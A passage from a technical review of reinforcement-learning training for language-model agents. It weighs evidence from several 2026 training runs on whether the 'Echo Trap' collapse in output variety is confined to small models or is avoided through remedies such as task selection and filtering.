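Average success is also a poor measure of variety. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average, at 58.3% and 57.4%. Astra passed 231 tasks every time and failed 147 every time, so its result never varied on three quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and failed 31 every time. Because this compares two different models rather than one model before and after training, it isn't evidence of an Echo Trap in Astra. For the trained Qwen model, a more informative measure would be the number of tasks it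 can still solve at least once in 20 attempts. The original model could solve 453.

### Other large training runs

*SETA* (2026) trains agents to work on a computer's command line and measures their success over several attempts before and after training. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, success on a single attempt rose from 40% to 43%, and success within five attempts from 54% to 58%. Training therefore didn't reduce the model's ability to find a solution on a later try. But the gain on single attempts is barely larger than the reported spread of 2.5 points, so training may have changed this model too little to reduce the variety of its outputs.

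*T1* (2026) describes a larger gain on similar tasks for a model that uses 10 billion of its 122 billion weights for each token. Supervised fine-tuning added 5.6 points and reinforcement learning another 14.6. The training used a critic the same size as the policy. RAGEN's PPO runs also had a critic and still collapsed, so a critic alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The choice of training tasks also mattered, as the model scored 47.2 on the main benchmark after training on one set and 59.9 after training on another.

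Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that its training method "sustains long, log-linear performance improvement" in a model with a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active. Log-linear usually means that each doubling of training adds about the same amount to the score. This is the strongest sign that reinforcement learning can run for a long time at large scale without a collapse. But the report's main results are in science, mathematics and programming, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that work over many turns.

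### Small models or missing remedies

The Echo Trap may be a defect of small models and simple training recipes. RAGEN's clearest collapses occurred in a model with 0.5 billion weights on puzzles it could rarely solve, while the larger model it trained on WebShop didn't collapse. A more capable model succeeds more often at the start, so more of its groups contain useful differences in reward. It may also know several ways to solve a task, which gives it more variety to lose before it gets stuck.

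On this reading, size matters mainly because it raises the success rate at the start. A model that almost never solves a task gets few useful groups, however large it is. A frontier model on a very hard research problem could therefore be in the same position as a tiny model on Sokoban. To separate the effect of size from that of starting success rate, researchers could give a small and a large model different puzzles, chosen so that both begin with the same success rate.

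Large runs may instead avoid the trap because their developers already use the remedies. The main ThinkingBox run used task selection, replacement of uniform groups and fresh rollouts, each of which counters a proposed cause of collapse. If these measures are why the run succeeded, its success supports the diagnosis. Such measures also help small models. Filtering prevented a collapse in RAGEN's FrozenLake runs without any change in model size.

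The published results favor a mixture of the two. The LoRA runs show that a model can improve without every remedy, at least for 20 to 26 steps, and the instability of larger models under BF16 shows that size does not protect against every kind of collapse. The results do not include a large agent trained for hundreds of steps on unselected tasks, with and without each remedy. Developers have little reason to pay for such a run, because they would expect the version without remedies to waste most of its computation on groups with equal rewards even if it never collapsed.
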